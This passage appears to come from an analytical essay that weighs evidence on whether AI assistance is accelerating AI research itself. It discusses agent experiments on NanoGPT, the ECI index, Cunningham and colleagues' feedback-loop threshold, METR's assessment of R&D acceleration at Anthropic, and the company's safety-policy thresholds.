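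Direct tests of AI agents doing research would be better evidence than these historical estimates. Cunningham and colleagues describe one in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The cost included the agents' inference and the chips for their experiments. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one small problem, so it is more useful as an example of what such a test can measure than as evidence of how good AI agents are at research.

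### What a straight line on the index can hide

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that no intelligence explosion is in sight. One of his reasons, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, is that AI progress shows no sign of speeding up yet. The ECI's straight line since 2024 seems to support him.

A straight line on a raw series such as the ECI is weak evidence either way, because the series can't separate gains made by AI researchers from gains made by adding compute. Suppose physical compute had been growing fivefold a year and algorithms had been adding a threefold gain. If compute growth then slowed to threefold while AI assistance raised the algorithmic gain to fivefold, effective compute would still grow 15-fold a year. The index would stay straight even though AI had sped up algorithmic progress by almost half. An upward bend could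 equally come from a faster build-up of chips.

Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* also relies on evidence closer to the research itself. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that every five ECI points double the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a person would take. By that rule, GPT-6 Astra should succeed at 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 11 hours. However, OpenAI's records of its own research tasks show that its models succeeded without help 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long. The July 2026 results were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year.

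The tasks differ, so part of this 44-fold gap may come from harder or less clearly defined work. The OpenAI figures are still good evidence that its models could not yet do long stretches of research alone. They are weaker evidence about how much those models helped, since a tool that needs frequent correction can save a researcher a lot of time.

### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI's help is strong enough to keep progress accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

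- the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which they set at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point
- the ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7 (one unit of natural logarithm), which they set at 6.5

The increase in research effort must then be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. The estimated increase so far is about 9 per cent per point. This comes from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

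They consider the fourfold gain an overestimate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, that gives only 2 to 4 per cent per point, so the loop would have to be 3.5 to 7 times stronger. Naam estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. Much of the gap between his view and the 9 per cent figure may therefore come from how far one trusts self-reported productivity.

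This calculation addresses the right question, but its inputs don't separate AI's contribution from that of added compute. The first quantity uses algorithmic progress measured while compute was growing quickly. If half of that progress depended on the growth in compute, the threshold would double to about 31 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues set this problem aside in their main estimate and discuss it in an appendix. They also expect AI's effect on research to grow as models improve, so an average over the past two years could understate the current value.

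Rising research costs also count against the loop. Noahpinion reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending. They conclude that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence so far. Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed Anthropic's training compute, staffing, and results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main estimate, as quoted by The Indian Express, is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

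METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. It separates the effects of compute and AI further than the ECI or Naam's argument does, because it could check Anthropic's compute records. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives reasons for caution. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

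Even if METR is right, the result doesn't show that AI can speed up research without more chips. Training compute was still growing, even if its growth hadn't accelerated. METR's published conclusion about compute also covers training, not the compute used for experiments. And AI assistants need chips to run, so a gain from AI can still depend on a large increase in inference compute.

Under the assumptions behind the crossing-time table, if scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, progress at 1.9 times the old rate means effective compute grows by 2.23 orders of magnitude a year instead of 1.18. With physical compute still growing fivefold a year, algorithms must be improving 3.2 times as fast as before. If hardware growth then stopped and the algorithmic rate held, crossing the gap of four orders of magnitude would take 2.6 years. If half the algorithmic gain depended on growing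 compute, it would take 5.2 years. At the old rate, it would take 3.4 years, so METR's estimate is compatible with the loop on fixed hardware being either faster or slower than normal progress.

Employees' reports suggest that AI's contribution may be growing quickly. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. By Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, doubling research effort would be enough to sustain acceleration if the newer model were less than about 4.5 ECI points better. But the productivity figures come from informal polls and interviews, and individual productivity is only one part of research effort.

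Anthropic's safety policy also distinguishes between the speed of progress and its cause. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), one threshold in the policy requires that overall progress be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that the increase be plausibly due to AI rather than compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

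Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his promise that Anthropic would publish an analysis within weeks. To answer the question about chips, the analysis would need to include the compute used for training, experiments and AI assistants.

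Developers could also test directly whether experiments would limit the loop. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, possibly using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If extra researchers helped much less when compute stayed fixed, that would suggest that experiments would be a limit.
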